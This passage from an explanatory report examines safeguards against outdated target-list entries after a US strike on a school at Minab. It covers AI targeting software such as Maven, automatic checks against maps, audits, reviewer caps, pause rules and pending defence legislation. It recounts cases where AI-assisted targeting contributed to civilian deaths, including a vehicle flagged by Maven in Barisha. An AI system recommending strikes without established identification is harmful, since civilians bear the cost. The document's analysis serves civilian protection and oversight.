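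A link between analysts' tools and the database would have addressed the 2019 fault most directly. Building the link is probably easier than deciding which remarks matter, because the tools may contain thousands, many of them trivial or mistaken. If the link only copies a remark into a notes field, the remark may go unread there too. A remark that questions what a building is for could instead put the entry on hold until the entry's owner replies. The remark should also keep its author and date. DIA's long-delayed replacement database might eventually make such links easier, but the military could adopt the hold without waiting for it.

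### Looking for new evidence

According to The Decoder, the retired general Jack Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. If vetting by the intelligence agencies were compulsory, commanders would not have to guess which targets are doubtful. But the agencies would have many more targets to vet, and without more staff they would spend less time on each one.

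A compromise would be to require vetting in certain cases, for example when nobody has observed the site's use for two years or when a school stands within the same walls. The harbour compound would then get a full check even though its folder looks in order. But vetters who read only the folder would still approve it.

Software could find some of these facts by comparing each entry with new satellite images and public maps. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope an automatic check against services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. It adds that the Pentagon later announced an initiative on agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The case for automatic checks is strong at Minab, where the school had a website and appeared in business listings.

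To illustrate the work involved in checking, suppose a list has 1,000 fixed sites, 20 of them wrongly labelled. In this invented example, the software flags 70 percent of the wrong entries and 5 percent of the correct ones. An analyst needs half an hour to check an entry and recognises 90 percent of errors when using new evidence.

| Check | Analyst hours | Wrong entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts reread every folder, without new evidence | 500 | 20 |
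| Analysts check a random 300 entries against new evidence | 150 | about 15 |
| Software compares every entry; analysts check only the 63 it flags | 32 | about 7 |
| Analysts check every entry against new evidence | 500 | 2 |

The automatic comparison removes most of the errors for about a sixteenth of the work of checking everything, so it is hard to justify leaving it out. But it still misses more than three times as many errors as the full check, so a commander would be wrong to treat the 937 unflagged entries as verified.

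The detection rate for wrong entries is unknown. Pentagon data published in 2024 and quoted by Air Force Times showed that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, and fewer than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts identified 84 percent. Those figures are old, and recognising an object is a different task from noticing that a building's use has changed. Bad weather should matter less for noticing a change, because there are years of clear days on which to photograph the building. But a clinic can move into a barracks without changing anything visible by satellite.

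Public maps can also be out of date, and several may have copied the same listing. People can edit some of them, so an armed force might mark its depots as schools to delay an attack, or someone might remove a real school's listing. A school on a map should therefore lead to a check by a person, not to automatic removal from the target list. For civilians, it matters more that planners do not treat a missing listing as evidence that a site is military.

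Some civilian places will be missing from every source. No map showed the families who slept in the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad, and none would show a clinic that opened last week in a rented house. Finding such places takes observation at the right hours, or information from residents and aid groups. The information must also reach the crew, which did not happen at Kunduz.

There is also some reason to be wary of using more AI to catch these errors. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. In one case it describes, the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster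 NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the software found a real vehicle and nobody established who was in it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a version of the investigation for Airwars, analyses early use of the technology in Somalia and again finds no evidence of less harm. A rise in deaths after new software arrives does not prove that the software caused it, because the number of strikes or the rules for them may also have changed. Those early systems also did a different job from the one Central Command now wants from Maven. In Barisha, AI added a target, while the checks introduced since Minab are supposed to find reasons to remove one. The same program can do both, but its ability to find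 reasons to remove targets needs to be tested separately.

### Auditing the list and limiting the load

A random audit could help a commander estimate how many errors remain, which none of these checks can do. If 2 percent of the entries on a long list are wrong, a sample of 300 would contain about six wrong ones, and the chance of drawing none is roughly one in 400. If each entry took half an hour to check, 20 analysts could finish the audit in a day. If they found several errors, the commander would have grounds to hold back the whole list, or at least the kind of entry that was repeatedly wrong.

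Auditors need their own evidence and definitions. Unit 8200 reportedly checked Lavender, its own system, and may have used a loose definition of an operative that it had set itself. An outside team would have to decide who legally counts as a fighter, then examine the training examples as well as the names on the list. It would also have to repeat the audit whenever officers lowered the threshold.

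Auditors may not be able to see how the software reached its results. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, warns that the military has difficulty inspecting proprietary targeting algorithms for biases that lead to misidentifying civilians. This would seriously hinder audits of a system that scores people. It matters less for a record like the one at Minab, because an auditor can check whether a building is a school without knowing how Maven ranked it.

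A daily cap on how many targets each reviewer may approve addresses lack of time. If each target needed half an hour, a reviewer could handle 16 in an eight-hour shift, and the 1,000 targets of the Iran war's first day would have required 63 reviewers. At three hours per target, they would have required 375 reviewers.

Even 375 is small compared with the number of staff that Maven reportedly saves. Reviewers could also have spread the work over the weeks before the war. Finding people with the right skills may be the harder problem. A cap only gives reviewers more time, which helps little if they have no other evidence to look at.

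### Pausing after a disaster

Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation of the system's role. The proposal is based on the "error budget" that software companies use. When a service fails more often than agreed, its engineers stop releasing new versions until they have fixed the cause. The Red Cross has made a similar but looser recommendation, to review operations afterwards and to retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality.

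After Minab the Pentagon did nearly the reverse. In March, while the investigation was still open, it made Maven a "program of record", which gives a system stable long-term funding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command already used it. Switching it off everywhere would disrupt far more than target lists, and commanders would resist strongly. Hudson's limit to comparable missions is meant to avoid that.

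A pause after the Minab strike could not have saved the children there, but it might have protected people at other sites with outdated labels, depending on what was paused. If Central Command had stopped using Maven and gone back to planning by hand, its staff would have worked from the same faulty database, with fewer automatic warnings. It would have been better to pause strikes on all fixed sites whose use nobody had recently confirmed, regardless of which software recommended them.

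The rule would also need someone to decide when the evidence is credible. Months after the Minab strike, the US government had not directly accepted blame. If the Pentagon decides, it can avoid a pause by not reaching a conclusion. If outside reports are enough to trigger one, an enemy has a reason to invent them. An inspector with access to classified records and a deadline of a few days could probably deal with both problems, because at that stage the inspector would only have to decide whether US forces may have hit a civilian site.

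### The cost of waiting

The military's main objection to such checks is that delay can also lead to deaths. International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War, Speeding 'Kill Chain'* reports a similar argument from supporters of Maven, who say it helped prioritise strikes that weakened Iran's ability to retaliate in the first days. If so, some soldiers and civilians within range of Iranian missiles may be alive because US forces moved quickly. A slower campaign might also have lasted longer.

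This argument is strong for launchers and weapons that are ready to fire. To test it on other targets, suppose a commander holds back 100 unchecked buildings for two days, two of them are civilian, and a strike on either would kill 20 people. A check that finds both saves 40 lives, so waiting loses more lives than it saves only if the other 98 sites would enable more than 40 deaths during those two days. That could easily be true of missile depots but seems much less likely for barracks, offices and naval stores, though their occupants may escape and fight later.

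The objection also has little force against linking the tools, showing the dates and rechecking fixed sites, which would not delay any strikes if analysts did them in peacetime. Caps and holds can delay a strike, so they need an exception for urgent threats. Commanders should have to claim that exception for each target separately, because if they could label a thousand buildings urgent in one war plan, the caps and holds would apply to none of them.

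### The offices and the law

Most of these safeguards raise questions that a person has to answer. A program that flags a possible clinic is of little use unless someone finds out whether it is one, and the Pentagon has been cutting the people who did that work. After the 2021 Kabul strike, then defense secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm. In 2022, Congress wrote the plan's main office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, into law. Hegseth's later cuts reportedly stopped the center's work on no-strike lists. An article in Just Security argues that AI tools which could strengthen civilian protection or compliance with the law of war remain "de-prioritized and underfunded" because the Pentagon develops military AI mainly to make its forces more lethal and effective.

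Congress has so far enacted little that applies to the target records. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying new ones, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If an assessment did not cover the database a model uses, the model could do well and still recommend a school as a target.

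According to Hudson, the House Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that support or materially influence target development and recommendations to attack. The policy would then cover decision-support systems such as Maven, which the directive on autonomous weapons does not.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own draft in June. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the systems it covers to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Such records could show what Maven displayed for a site like the school. The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If this included wrong entries that someone caught in time, the military could learn from errors that killed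 nobody. But an outdated record may not count as a system failure, since the software that read it worked as intended.

The draft makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that systems work in realistic conditions. In its budget request the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. A realistic test of target checking need not be expensive. Testers could plant known errors in a practice list, such as a clinic still listed as a barracks, and count how many the software and the staff find. Such tests would also supply the evidence missing for nearly every safeguard discussed here.

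A provision from Senator Mark Kelly is meant to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. The Pentagon says humans had that authority at Minab. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell (2026) welcome the Senate's efforts to regulate military AI but find that important gaps remain in protecting civilians.

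As Hudson and the Arms Control Association describe them, the AI provisions from the House and Senate committees would not block a target-list entry on the grounds that nobody had checked it for years. The provisions were also not yet law. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, but the Senate's version had cleared only the committee. Congress was still working on the legislation in early December.
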